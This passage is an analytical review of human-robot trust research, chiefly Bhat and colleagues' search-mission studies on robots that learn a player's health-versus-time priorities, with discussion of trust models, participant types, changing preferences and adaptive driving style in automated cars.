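If successes and failures count equally, her long-run trust in a robot that always recommends waiting equals the threat probability. It should therefore rise as threats become more common, and the researchers' explanation does concern lower levels of risk. But if failures count for 50 and successes for 20, her trust stays below one half until more than 71% of buildings contain a threat. This may be why trust was low over so much of the range.

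In the model, an extremely cautious player would trust a robot more if it were less cautious, even though it would serve her worse. A robot with a weight of 0.8 would send her into all ten buildings, and she would count nine successes and one failure. But she would lose almost twice as many points, measured by her own weights.

This assumes that people judge advice only by its immediate result. Bhat and colleagues found some support for that assumption in 2022, as a participant's trust often fell when the recommended option turned out to be worse and rose when it turned out to be better. But people do not always judge precautions this way. Few would think advice to wear a seat belt was bad because the journey ended safely. If the player can see that the drone reported a small but real danger, she may forgive the robot for being careful, and the low trust in the simulation would then overstate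 the problem.

A milder form of the same conflict appears when the weight is near 0.5. If the player and the robot both have a weight of 0.52, the robot recommends going in even when the scan reads 0.9, because its weight is below the tipping point of 0.53. The player agrees with this recommendation on average, but counts it as a failure whenever there is a gunman inside. The same happens at a reading of 0.7 for matched pairs with any weight between 0.5 and 0.59. Bhat and colleagues mention that trust can be lower at the boundaries between regions even when values are aligned.

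From the extreme case, they conclude that fully aligning a robot with its user may not always be best, since it could reduce both trust and performance when the user is extremely risk-averse. They suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none, but leave this to future research. In their model, that middle ground could be as simple as a cap on the robot's health weight. A cap of 0.9 would stop the robot from recommending protection at buildings where the scan reads 0.1, and would leave its advice to most other players unchanged.

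How much a cap harms performance depends on whose weights are used to measure it. With a cap, the team would finish sooner, which most people would consider better. But the extremely cautious player would suffer more injuries than she considers acceptable, and her higher trust would partly reflect luck at buildings where she took a risk she didn't want. A designer who adopts the middle ground to increase trust therefore puts the player's reaction to the advice ahead of the values the robot has learned from her.

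### How much "the full spectrum" covers

Bhat and colleagues write that their simulations suggest an adaptive robot can maintain trust "across the full spectrum of human values". The results support this for most of the range they varied. The claim is less certain for extremely cautious players, because an adaptive robot that accurately learns such a player's weight will start to give the advice that produced low trust in the matched pair.

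This could happen quickly. Suppose the player refuses to go in at one building where the scan reads 0.9 and at two where it reads 0.1. If we ignore any acceptances in between, these three refusals would raise the robot's average guess from 0.5 to about 0.93, and it would then recommend waiting at nearly every building. The paper reports that the adaptive robot kept the trust of players above one half, but does not discuss whether this advantage shrinks near the extreme.

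The simulation represents a person's values as a single number, the balance between health and time. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) treated values more broadly. They had 89 people team up with five agents to study how similarity in personal values affects trust. A robot in the search mission can match a player's health weight perfectly without sharing any of the player's other values.

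When the simulated players judge advice, they fall into only two types, those with a weight below one half and those with a weight above it. A player at 0.6 and a player at 0.99 agree about every success and failure. Their exact weights affect only what they choose when they ignore the robot, and therefore how quickly the robot learns about them. To keep the trust of nearly everyone in the simulation, a robot mainly has to work out which type each player is and avoid being too cautious.

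The simulated players follow the equations that the robot uses to interpret them. A good result therefore shows that the method can work if its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for people.

The trust settings taken from real participants make the simulation somewhat more realistic, but they do not remove this problem. In 2022, Bhat and colleagues divided the 45 participants into three groups. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" was fairly high and followed the model closely. "Disbelievers" were also predictable but generally reported low trust, while the trust of "oscillators" changed rapidly and was harder to predict. A simulated player with an oscillator's settings still updates trust by the model's rule, so it probably behaves more regularly than the real person did. In the drone experiment that Guo and Yang analysed, four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost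 throughout. Better-matched advice might do little to raise such people's trust, whatever their values.

The comparison also depends heavily on the fixed robot's weight of 0.5. A robot fixed at 0.75 would recommend waiting at dangerous buildings and going in at safe ones. By the arithmetic in the table, it would keep the trust of every player whose weight is above one half, and lose the trust of those below one half when threats were common. No fixed weight suits both types, so adaptation has an advantage in the model if the population is mixed, but the size of that advantage depends on the mixture and on the fixed weight.

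Suppose that 80% of players have weights above 0.5 and the threat probability is 0.7. Average long-run trust would be 0.44 in a robot with its weight fixed at 0.5 and 0.86 in one fixed at 0.75. If no players were extreme, trust in an adaptive robot that learned perfectly would approach 1, a gain of 0.56 over the first robot but only 0.14 over the second. Bhat and colleagues expect most people to care more about health than time in this task, so a robot fixed at 0.5 is easy to outperform. When Bhat, Shi and colleagues ran the mission with people and based the fixed weights on an informed prior that leaned towards health, adaptation did not increase trust.

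## Three experiments with people in the search mission

Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang compared the three robot designs with human players in a small pilot in 2023 and in two larger experiments, which Bhat and Shi presented at a conference in March 2024. In Experiment 1, 30 people worked with robots that had an informed prior, built from the choices of earlier players. In Experiment 2, 24 people worked with robots that had the uninformed, uniform prior. People trusted the adaptive learner no more than the fixed robots in Experiment 1, but much more in Experiment 2. The gap appeared because the fixed robots did much worse in Experiment 2, while the adaptive robot did no better.

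There may be only two independent experiments. The pilot had 12 participants and used the same design and uniform prior as Experiment 2, and Bhat and colleagues wrote at the time that they were collecting more data. They don't say in any of their papers whether those 12 people are among the 24 in Experiment 2, so the pilot can't count as separate confirmation. The book chapter with the simulation also reports an experiment with 24 people, but its results table is identical to Experiment 2's, so it adds no new participants.

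### What the players did

Everyone played three missions of 40 buildings, one with each design. Bhat and colleagues gave the players 25 minutes per mission and placed gunmen in 23 of the buildings. Waiting for the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, so a player who sent for it at every building would spend about ten of the 25 minutes waiting. Each injury took away five points of health, so a player who never sent for the robot would lose 115 points, which is more than the soldier has if health starts at 100.

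The researchers had each person play with all three robots because their 2022 study had found large differences between people in how trust develops. If different people had rated each robot, those differences could have hidden the effect of the robot's design. They varied the order of the robots with a Latin square, a set of three orders in which each robot comes first once, second once and third once.

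This balances out practice and tiredness, but it does not fully deal with one robot's influence on the ratings of the next. In any single square of this size, each design comes either first or immediately after the same other design. For example, the adaptive learner might always follow the non-learner, and be rated higher because of the contrast or lower because the non-learner had put the player in a bad mood. Using all six possible orders would have balanced this too.

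Before each mission, the players moved a slider to show how much health and time mattered to them. The researchers used the answer to score the team:

$$\text{performance} = w \times (\%\text{ health left}) + (1-w) \times (\%\text{ time left})$$

Here $w$ is the health weight the player reported. A player who reports 0.7 and finishes with 60% of health and 20% of time left scores 48. The score measures the team by the player's own priorities, which suits a study of value alignment. But the players gave a new rating before each mission, so the score could change even if the outcome did not. If this player had reported 0.5, the same mission would have scored 40.

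After each mission, the players also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about workload. The researchers used five of its six scales, leaving out physical demand. The results on perceived performance come from the scale on which players rated how well they thought they had performed.

### What the researchers found

The table gives the average scores. Trust on the slider is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and agreements are out of 40.

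| Measure | Exp. 1: non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 1: adaptive learner | Exp. 2: non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 2: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Muir's trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
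| Agreements | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Reliance intentions (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 2, the designs differed statistically significantly on every measure except team performance, while in Experiment 1 they did so only on reliance intentions. A difference is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

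In Experiment 2, players trusted the adaptive learner much more than the non-learner. The average difference was 0.23, and the published averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.32. The adaptive learner also scored 26 points higher on Muir's questionnaire, and players agreed with it at about seven more buildings.

In Experiment 2, trust in the fixed robots was lower after the last building than its average over the mission, while trust in the adaptive learner ended close to its average. In Experiment 1, trust in all three robots ended above its average. One lucky or unlucky outcome can sway that last rating because it is a single answer, but the same pattern appears in the averages of both fixed robots, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

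The pilot gave weaker evidence for the same pattern as Experiment 2. The adaptive learner scored higher than both fixed designs on Muir's questionnaire and on agreements. People's average trust in it was significantly higher than in the non-learner, but not significantly higher than in the non-adaptive learner. After the last building, people also trusted it more than the non-adaptive learner, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

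The two fixed robots scored almost the same in Experiment 2. The researchers had expected the non-adaptive learner's better predictions to change its advice somewhat, but its average trust score was only 0.03 higher than the other fixed robot's, and players agreed with it on only half a building more. Learning a player's priorities seems to have increased trust and agreement very little unless the robot also acted on those priorities.

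### The prior also set the fixed robots' weights

In Experiment 2, people trusted the robot that adapted to them more than the robots that did not. This difference also depends on those other robots' weights, which came from the prior.

Bhat and colleagues state directly that the uniform prior also set the fixed robots' weights in the pilot. With the average of that prior as their weight, the fixed robots would have given the same risky advice as the robot fixed at 0.5 in the simulation. The researchers' chapter gives 0.5 only for the simulation, and the conference paper on Experiments 1 and 2 gives no fixed weight. However, Bhat and Shi explain the result of Experiment 1 by saying that an accurate prior leaves little room for further alignment, which makes sense only if the fixed robots used the prior too.

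The results support this. A non-learner never updates its estimate of the player, so the prior can affect its advice only by setting its weights. If it had used the same weights in both experiments, average trust in it should have been similar. But average trust was 0.73 in Experiment 1 and 0.42 in Experiment 2, a larger difference than the one between the adaptive and fixed robots within Experiment 2.

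Bhat and Shi built the informed prior by starting from a uniform prior and running their learning algorithm on data from the 2022 search mission. The result was an average distribution of weights for the population, with more weight on health. The new participants were students at the same university, so a robot with these average weights suited most of them before it had observed any of their choices.

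Experiment 2 therefore compares an adaptive robot with a fixed robot that has a poor default. It shows that a robot with no information about its users can gain a lot of trust by learning from them, but not that an adaptive robot earns more trust than a fixed robot whose designers have studied its users. Experiment 1 is closer to that comparison, and adaptation had no benefit in it.

Experiment 1 had only 30 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit from the adaptive learner, but is unlikely to have missed a large one. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores on Muir's questionnaire, from about 13 points in favour of the non-learner to about one point in favour of the adaptive learner. A gain close to the 26 points in Experiment 2 would be well outside this interval.

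The well-informed non-learner in Experiment 1 even scored higher on average trust (0.73) than the adaptive learner that started uninformed in Experiment 2 (0.65). Chance could easily explain a gap of that size between groups of 30 and 24 people. The gap of about 14 points on Muir's questionnaire is harder to explain by chance, but it is only suggestive, because different people rated the two robots and had different robots to compare them with. Players in Experiment 2 met the adaptive learner alongside two robots that gave bad advice, while players in Experiment 1 met three robots that all gave good advice.

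If the gap is real, the adaptive robot's early mistakes may explain it. A robot with an informed prior can avoid most of them. To test this, researchers would need to give the same people a fixed robot with an informed prior and an adaptive robot with a uniform prior.

The value of adaptation to a designer depends on what data are already available. Data from a few dozen earlier users were enough to match the adaptive robot's trust scores in a group of similar students. Bhat and Shi point out that an accurate prior is harder to get for a more varied population. As in the simulation, no fixed weight suits both cautious and hurried people, so adaptation could help a mixed population even with plenty of earlier data.

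### Lower intentions to rely on the adaptive robot

The only significant result in Experiment 1 favored the non-learner. Players' intention to rely on the robot averaged 4.34 on the seven-point scale for the non-learner and 3.70 for the adaptive learner. Bhat and Shi had not expected this. They suggest that the adaptive robot made small adjustments to its weights even though the prior was already good, and that these adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable to players. According to teamwork research they cite, people need to be able to predict what a teammate will do.

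This is plausible because, with an accurate prior, adjusting the weights can't improve the advice much, so any downside of changing the advice would be easier to see. In Experiment 2, the adaptive robot had to move much further from its starting weights, and players still intended to rely on it more than on the fixed robots. If they disliked the changes there, the better advice must have outweighed that dislike.

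But Bhat and Shi didn't measure how predictable the players found each robot, and they report only total scores for Muir's questionnaire. If the version they used included a question about predictability, as common versions do, the answers to it would be a first check. A better test would be to tell some players in advance that the robot was learning from their choices. If surprise was the problem, the warning should reduce it.

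The unexpected result could also be due to chance. Bhat and Shi compared the designs on the seven measures in the table. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, at least one comparison would be significant about 30% of the time. The measures overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but one unexpected result out of seven is weak evidence. However, the adaptive learner also did slightly worse than the non-learner on Muir's questionnaire, workload and team performance. None of these differences was significant, and they are not independent, but they make a small real disadvantage somewhat more believable.

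The robot may also have learned the wrong weights. It began with weights that suited most players, and it may have changed them too much in response to a few unusual choices. A robot that already gave more weight to health could have become so cautious that it recommended waiting at buildings that were almost certainly empty. If the players followed its recommendations, agreement would stay high while the team lost time. The scores for agreement and performance are consistent with this, but also with chance. The weights that the robot had learned by the end of each mission would show whether this happened.

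### More trust without clearly better performance

In Experiment 2, adaptation made the work feel easier. Average workload was 31.1 with the adaptive learner, compared with 38.2 and 39.8 with the fixed robots. Players felt less frustrated and thought they performed better with the adaptive learner than with either fixed robot. Effort also differed significantly across the three robots.

Their measured performance did not clearly improve. The average score rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 51.6 with the adaptive learner, but scores varied so much between players that the difference was not significant. In Experiment 1 the average fell by almost the same amount, from 61.5 to 55.8, and that difference was not significant either. The experiments therefore support only the claim about trust in the University of Michigan's press release, which said the study had demonstrated improvements in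 both trust and team performance. Bhat and Shi's statement that the adaptive strategy maintained the same performance is also slightly too strong, because a result that isn't significant leaves room for a modest gain or loss.

Bhat and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the information on the screen. Before every building, the players saw the drone's estimate of the danger and the average search times with and without the armoured robot. This was usually enough to decide without the robot's help, so they made similar choices whichever robot they had. Only the adaptive learner came to recommend what the players were going to do anyway. The researchers think this agreement raised trust and reduced workload.

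If they are right, the higher agreement in Experiment 2 doesn't show that people relied more on the robot. The trust ratings would then measure how much people liked the robot's advice, and there would be little sign that the advice affected their decisions.

This explanation also conflicts with the robot's model of the player, in which people follow advice they dislike with a probability equal to their trust. Under that rule, a cautious player with a trust of 0.65 would follow such advice much more often than one with a trust of 0.42. People who decide almost everything for themselves don't fit the rule, and a robot that uses it will misjudge how much it can learn when they accept advice. The robot evidently still learned enough to match most of their choices, perhaps from their refusals.

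The extra trust was probably justified in one respect, because the adaptive robot gave better advice by the players' own standards. The players also thought they performed better, but the measured difference could be due to chance. An adviser that agrees with people may make them feel more competent than they are, which could matter when they need it to catch their mistakes.

A better test of whether adaptation improves performance would use a task in which the robot knows something important that the person doesn't. If the scans had been less informative, players in the search mission would have had to rely more on the robot's extra information about threats. Advice that ignored their priorities would then have done more harm, and so would trusting an adaptive robot that was wrong about the danger.

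### How far the experiments support the simulation

Bhat and colleagues present the results from the 24 players as a check on their simulation. The check is useful but covers only a small part of what the simulation explored.

The model agrees well with the results for the fixed robots. If those robots had a weight of 0.5 and used the simulation's losses, they would always have recommended going in. A cautious player would count this advice as a success at the 17 buildings without a gunman and as a failure at the other 23. In the model, her long-run trust would then be 0.43 if successes and failures count equally, or 0.23 with Guo and Yang's illustrative steps, in which failures count for more. The players' trust in the two fixed robots after the last building was between those values, at 0.33 and 0.35.

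The model overestimates trust in the adaptive robot. It predicts that trust will approach 1 when scans are reliable, but the players' trust ended at 0.64. Even in Experiment 1, where all three robots gave well-matched advice from the start, trust ended between 0.76 and 0.81. Misleading scans could account for some of the shortfall, especially if failures affect trust more than successes do. Some people may also be reluctant to give any robot a score near the top of the scale.

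More importantly, the players probably covered only a narrow range of values. The informed prior leans towards health, which suggests that few of them preferred speed. The low trust in the fixed robots in Experiment 2 also suggests this, because hurried players in the simulation trusted a robot with a weight of 0.5 as much as an adaptive one. Experiment 2 therefore mainly tested cautious people with risk-taking robots, one of the four pairings in the simulation.

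It offers little evidence about people in a hurry, and none about whether an adaptive robot can keep the trust of extremely cautious people, whose trust was low in the simulation even with perfectly matched weights. The players rated their priorities before every mission, so the researchers could have compared trust between those who favoured health and those who favoured time, but the published results pool everyone. With 24 people, any group that favoured time would probably have been too small for a useful comparison.

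The experiment also tested only one level of danger, with gunmen in 57.5% of buildings, which the researchers treat as high risk. They found that alignment helped at this level. Their claim that alignment matters little when threats are rare is still based only on the simulation.

All participants were University of Michigan students, with average ages between 21 and 23, and the pilot recruited only engineering students. They worked with each robot for at most 25 minutes of mission time, which may be too short to show whether people get used to a robot that changes its advice, or whether they gradually stop checking advice that nearly always agrees with them.

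The participants also had little to lose, since the only injuries were to a character in a game. This matters because trust, as Lee and See define it, involves being vulnerable. A patient whose rehabilitation robot sets painful exercises might react more strongly to bad advice.

The trust slider may have made people's judgements fit the model more closely than they otherwise would have. The screen showed the latest advice and outcome with every rating, which encourages people to judge the advice by its immediate result, as they do in the model. Someone who rated the robot only once, after the whole mission, might give more weight to whether its advice had seemed reasonable beforehand. Players filled in Muir's questionnaire after the mission, and it showed the same large gain in Experiment 2. This is reassuring, although they had already rated the robot forty times by then.

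### Follow-ups since 2024

There appears to be no direct replication so far. Bhat's *Publications* lists no later experiment with people in the search mission. The 2025 study by Bhat and colleagues of weights that change during a mission compared robots only in simulation.

The closest independent evidence comes from an experiment by Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They studied what happens when a robot is wrong about its partner's attitude to risk. Participants played seven games in which a person and a robot pursue a target together and can take risks to catch it. Smith and Zhang trained one robot to work with cautious partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones, then paired each type of person with the right robot or the wrong one.

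To get both cautious and risk-taking players, the researchers told some people that the game had a high chance of a large penalty and others that it had a low chance of a small one. They left out eight people who did not behave as intended and analysed the other 38.

With the wrong robot, teams earned significantly less reward, completed fewer games successfully, and took longer per game. Teams took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was risk-seeking, so the robot worked against the person's risk preference in both cases. People rated the wrong robot as less trustworthy on average, and their trust in it fell over time.

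Smith and Zhang included people at both ends of the range, which fills part of the gap left by the Michigan experiments. They also found the effect on performance that did not appear in the search-mission experiments. The difference may come from the task, because the search-mission players could ignore bad advice, whereas a person who shares a pursuit with a robot is affected by whatever the robot does.

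However, Smith and Zhang's robots did not learn during the games, so the result shows that mismatched attitudes to risk lower trust, but not that a robot can regain that trust by adapting. The participants' attitudes were also temporary reactions to what they had been told about the penalties, and people may care less about such a preference than about their own. Excluding participants who did not adopt the intended attitude also made the two groups differ more than people in a random sample would.

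A related paper, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (2025), studies an artificial agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk and adapts to it. In simulation, teams with this agent performed better and scored higher on a measure of predictability than teams with an agent that assumed its partner was rational. This is some evidence that adaptation doesn't have to make a robot harder to predict, but because the partners were simulated, it doesn't show whether people would find the robot predictable.

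## Differences between people that one fixed weight misses

The adaptive robot in the search mission treats a person's values as one fixed number, and its designers expect the person to trust the robot once it gets that number right. But some people's trust barely responds to how well a robot performs, and many people's priorities probably shift with circumstances, such as when time is running out.

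### Three patterns of trust

Guo and Yang tested the Beta trust model in 2020 on a drone experiment with 39 people. The drones were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For most people, trust fluctuated at first and then settled, as the model predicts. But some people's ratings kept differing from the predictions, and four people hardly trusted the drones at all.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants by two numbers. The first was the model's typical error in predicting a person's trust ratings. They gave the model the other 38 people's data, plus the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and had it predict the rest. The second was the average logarithm of the person's trust ratings. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.02 to 0.2 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 1, so people who nearly always rate their trust close to zero end up far from everyone else.

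Guo and Yang then used k-means clustering, which treats each person as a point on a graph of these two numbers. The method places a chosen number of centres on the graph, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They looked for the "elbow", the point after which adding another group makes the existing ones only slightly tighter, and settled on three groups.

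Bhat and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with 45 people in the search mission and gave them questionnaires about personality and attitudes to automation. The table shows the statistically significant differences they found between the groups.

| Type | How trust behaves | Traits measured before the mission | Ratings after the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | Follows performance, generally high | Higher expectations of automation than disbelievers | Highest trust |
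| Oscillators | Changes rapidly, hard to predict | More extroverted than disbelievers, with higher expectations of automation | Trust in between on Muir's questionnaire; more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers |
| Disbelievers | Predictable, generally low | Lowest expectations of automation | Lowest trust on Muir's questionnaire |

Bhat and colleagues also describe disbelievers as less agreeable. Agreeableness differed across the three groups overall, but no comparison between two groups reached significance, so this is weaker evidence than the result on expectations. The oscillators' frustration is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it only afterwards. Frustration could have made their trust swing, or a robot they found erratic could have caused both the frustration and the swings in trust.

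In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan ran a larger experiment, in which 130 people did a simulated surveillance task with the help of an automated threat detector. They found the same three types, with 91 Bayesian decision makers and 14 and 25 people in the other two groups. Participants had completed a survey of 28 personal characteristics before the task, and the groups differed significantly on seven: masculinity, positive affect (a tendency to feel good), extraversion, neuroticism, intellect, high expectations of automation, and performance expectancy (how much people expect a system to help them do the task). If the groups did not really differ on any of the 28, chance would still produce one or two significant differences on average, so some of the seven are probably real. Extraversion and high expectations are the most convincing, because they also separated the groups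 in 2022. Agreeableness did not separate them again.

### How real the types are

The three studies come from the same laboratory. K-means will divide any set of points into groups, even if people vary smoothly. Guo and Yang chose the average logarithm of trust because they had already noticed the four people with very low ratings, so using that measure again makes a group of disbelievers more likely to reappear.

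In the 2020 and 2022 studies, an oscillator is someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Their trust may really swing, or it may be orderly but depend on something the model leaves out.

In the search mission, values could be that missing factor. The 2022 robot did not learn each player's weights, so it could record a success where the player saw a failure. Suppose the robot tells a hurried player to wait for the armoured robot, and there is a gunman inside. The robot predicts that the player's trust will rise, but he is annoyed about the delay and moves the slider down. After enough buildings like this, the analysis could class him as an oscillator, even though his trust follows the robot's performance by his own standard. If the advice displeased him often enough, he might look like a disbeliever instead.

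An adaptive robot would help such people a lot. However, value mismatch is unlikely to explain all the oscillators and disbelievers, because both types also appeared in the two surveillance studies. In those tasks an alert is either right or wrong, whatever the person's priorities, although people may still disagree about whether a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. Repeating the clustering with an adaptive robot in the search mission could separate the explanations by showing whether the two groups shrink.

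### What matched weights can do for each type

None of the three clustering studies used a robot that learned people's weights, so we can only infer how each type would react to one. Bayesian decision makers should react much as the simulated players do, trusting the robot more as its advice improves.

Disbelievers probably would not come to trust the robot within one mission. The trust model can represent such a person with a large starting total of bad experiences and a small step for each success. If the totals start at 5 good and 95 bad, and each success adds 1, then 40 perfect recommendations in a row raise trust only from 0.05 to 0.32. Trust would reach 0.5 only after 90. The model may still overestimate this person's trust, because it assumes that every success raises trust, and someone who has decided not to trust robots may ignore the successes.

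The robot would still learn a disbeliever's weights quickly, because distrustful people decide for themselves. So it could soon be giving a disbeliever excellent advice but gaining very little trust.

For oscillators, better advice might raise the average level of trust without stopping the swings. The *Sitemap* of Bhat's website lists a project on oscillators called "Trust Dynamics with Discounting of Performance History". The title suggests that oscillators may swing because they give recent experiences more weight than old ones. Suppose a person's running totals shrink by a fifth before each new experience adds 20 to one of them. After a long run of successes, the good total levels off at 100 and the bad total is close to zero. One failure then cuts trust from about 1 to 0.8, however long the run was. Without discounting, and ignoring the starting totals, a failure after 40 successes would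 cut it only to 0.98. Even a perfectly matched robot sometimes gives advice that turns out badly, so it would keep losing and regaining such a person's trust.

This further limits the claim by Bhat and colleagues that adaptation keeps trust across the full range of values, because a robot could suit every health weight and still fail to gain the trust of a minority of people at each weight. In the 2024 surveillance experiment, 30% of participants were not Bayesian decision makers, though the share may well differ for other tasks and populations.

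An average trust score can hide such a minority. In the search-mission experiment with the uninformed prior, trust in the adaptive robot averaged 0.65. If 70% of the players had trusted it at 0.8 and 30% at 0.3, the average would also have been 0.65. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but the players' individual ratings would.

A robot that needs to know how much a person trusts it could ask more often. When Guo and Yang gave their model a new rating after every second trial, its typical error was 0.059, compared with 0.085 when it got one every 25 trials. Frequent questions take time and attention, so it would make sense to reserve them for people whose trust the model predicts badly. Bhat and colleagues suggest using different trust models for different types of people, and note that a robot with a trust model may not be feasible for everyone.

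### Weights that change with the situation

The alternative to a constant health weight is a state-dependent reward function, in which the weight depends on the current state of the mission:

$$R(s) = -w(s)\,h - (1-w(s))\,c$$

As before, $h$ is the health lost and $c$ is the time lost. The state $s$ could include how much health and time the player has left. A player might have a health weight of 0.6 for most of the mission and 0.4 in the last few minutes.

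In the 2025 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, a robot whose weights varied with the state did better than one with constant weights, especially when missions passed through more of the possible states. The function that set the varying weights was learned from online workers. The result is to be expected, since a constant weight fits well if the player stays healthy and has plenty of time throughout.

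The researchers may have needed to choose the risk levels to bring out a difference because, in the search mission, a change in the player's health weight changes the best advice only at some buildings. Considering one building at a time, a robot with a health weight of 0.6 recommends waiting only when the chance of a threat is above 0.67, and one with a weight of 0.8 only when it is above 0.25. If the player's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the best advice changes only where the chance is between 0.25 and 0.67. In the 2024 simulation most scans read close to 0.1 or 0.9, so a robot that missed this change would hardly ever give the wrong advice.

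A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 matters much more, because a player with a weight below one half always wants to go in. Suppose the weight falls after 30 buildings, all with good advice, and seven of the last ten buildings contain gunmen. A robot that still assumes 0.6 would recommend waiting at all seven. If the totals start at 30 for successes and 20 for failures, and each success adds 20 and each failure adds 50, the player's trust would drop from 0.97 to 0.65 by the end of the mission.

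It is hard to guess which way the weights will move. *Risk Preferences Over Health*, a study in health economics, reports that people seek risk when their health is poor and are most averse to it when their health is perfect. Many designers would probably assume the opposite, that an injured player becomes more careful. Health points in a game are very different from quality of life, so the study doesn't predict what players will do, but it is a good reason to collect data first. The effect may also be non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction as health falls. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, describe animal studies in which an animal's internal state had a complex and sometimes non-monotonic effect on its attitude to risk.

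State-dependent weights also need far more data. If a robot divides health and time into five levels each, it has 25 weights to learn instead of one, and most combinations would never come up in a mission with only 40 choices. Data from many online workers solve this problem, but they describe how a typical person's priorities shift, and one person may ease off as time runs out while another panics. As a compromise, a designer could take the shape of the function from the group and learn only the overall level of caution from the individual's choices.

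The 2025 result has the same weakness as the earlier simulation. The simulated players probably followed the function that the robot had learned, so the robot could predict how their priorities would change. Real players would depart from that function, and the benefit would probably be smaller.

### Noticing that preferences have changed

A state-dependent function can only handle changes that depend on something the robot can observe, such as the time. People also change their minds for reasons the robot cannot observe, such as remembering an appointment or getting bored. The robot then has to detect the change from the player's choices.

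*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a way to detect when a person's intent changes. The robot applies inverse reinforcement learning to a short window of recent observations and uses the resulting estimate to update its belief about the person's reward weights. It then measures how far the new belief diverges from the previous one. A large divergence suggests that the person's intent has changed.

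Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a player is cautious. If the next window lowers this to 85%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between two beliefs, is only about 0.01. If the window lowers it to 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. Any threshold between those values would flag the second change and ignore the first.

Hughes and colleagues designed the method for both sudden changes and gradual drift. Drift is harder to flag, because a player can go from cautious to hurried in many small steps, none of which crosses the threshold. The robot can still adjust its advice, since it also updates its belief after each window.

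The length of the window involves a trade-off, which an invented example can illustrate. A cautious player walks into one dangerous-looking building in five, on a whim or by mistake. If she starts to hurry, she walks into four in five. The robot concludes that she is in a hurry if she entered more than half of the dangerous-looking buildings in its window. The last column is for the case where she had waited at every building in the window before she started to hurry.

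| Choices in the window | Chance at any moment of a false alarm | Average number of choices needed to detect a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6% | 3.8 |
| 9 | 2% | 6.3 |

A robot that uses only her last choice reacts almost at once, but it is wrong a fifth of the time while she is still cautious. One that uses her last nine choices is rarely wrong, but it would take about 11 buildings, more than a quarter of the mission, to detect that she is in a hurry. That estimate assumes that 23 of the 40 buildings look dangerous, as many as contained gunmen in the Michigan experiments.

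The better window length depends on which mistake does more harm. A false alarm makes the robot switch its advice for no reason the player can see, which may make it seem unpredictable. If the robot reacts slowly, it keeps giving advice that no longer suits her. When a player's preferences rarely change, most alarms from a short window will be false, so a longer window makes more sense.

These figures also assume that the player decides alone. If she trusts the robot, she may follow its outdated advice for a while, which delays detection.

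Changes in trust can also look like changes in values. Suppose a hurried player trusts the robot and repeatedly accepts its advice to wait. Then his trust collapses after one bad outcome, and he starts refusing that advice. His health weight has not changed, but a robot that assumes his trust is steady would infer that he has gone from cautious to hurried. Oscillators would probably cause this confusion most often, since the robot's trust model predicts them worst.

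Hughes and colleagues found in simulation that their method could track changing preferences and that a robot could use it to improve team performance. Bhat and colleagues' comparison five years later was also a simulation, so neither study shows how people respond when a robot revises its estimate of their preferences mid-task. A robot could also ask people directly. Players in the Michigan experiments already rated the importance of health and time before each mission, and a robot could repeat that question when the choices in its window no longer fit its estimate.

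## Automated cars that adapt their driving style

A passenger in an automated car can't ignore a robot whose priorities don't suit them, as a player in the search mission can. If the car follows a lorry too closely, the passenger feels the mismatch at once and can end it only by taking the controls or switching the automation off. Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) warn in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs* that a mismatch in driving style can lead passengers to do either.

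Passengers also have less to judge the robot by, because nearly every car journey ends safely, whether the car drove gently or hard. They have to go by how the ride feels. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset of passengers' ratings during automated drives, discomfort had a strong negative correlation with trust. A smoother ride could therefore raise trust ratings without making the car safer.

For automated cars, the value profile is a preference between caution and speed. Researchers call the cautious end of the range "defensive" and the other end "aggressive". The preference shows in how hard the car accelerates, how often it changes lanes and how much room it leaves behind the car in front. Researchers often measure that room as headway, which is the distance divided by the speed. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 45 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds.

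### The style people drive and the style they choose

Engineers have mostly assumed that people want a car to drive the way they do. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) call this the dominant presumption. If it were true, a car could learn its owner's driving preferences by applying inverse reinforcement learning to how the owner drives.

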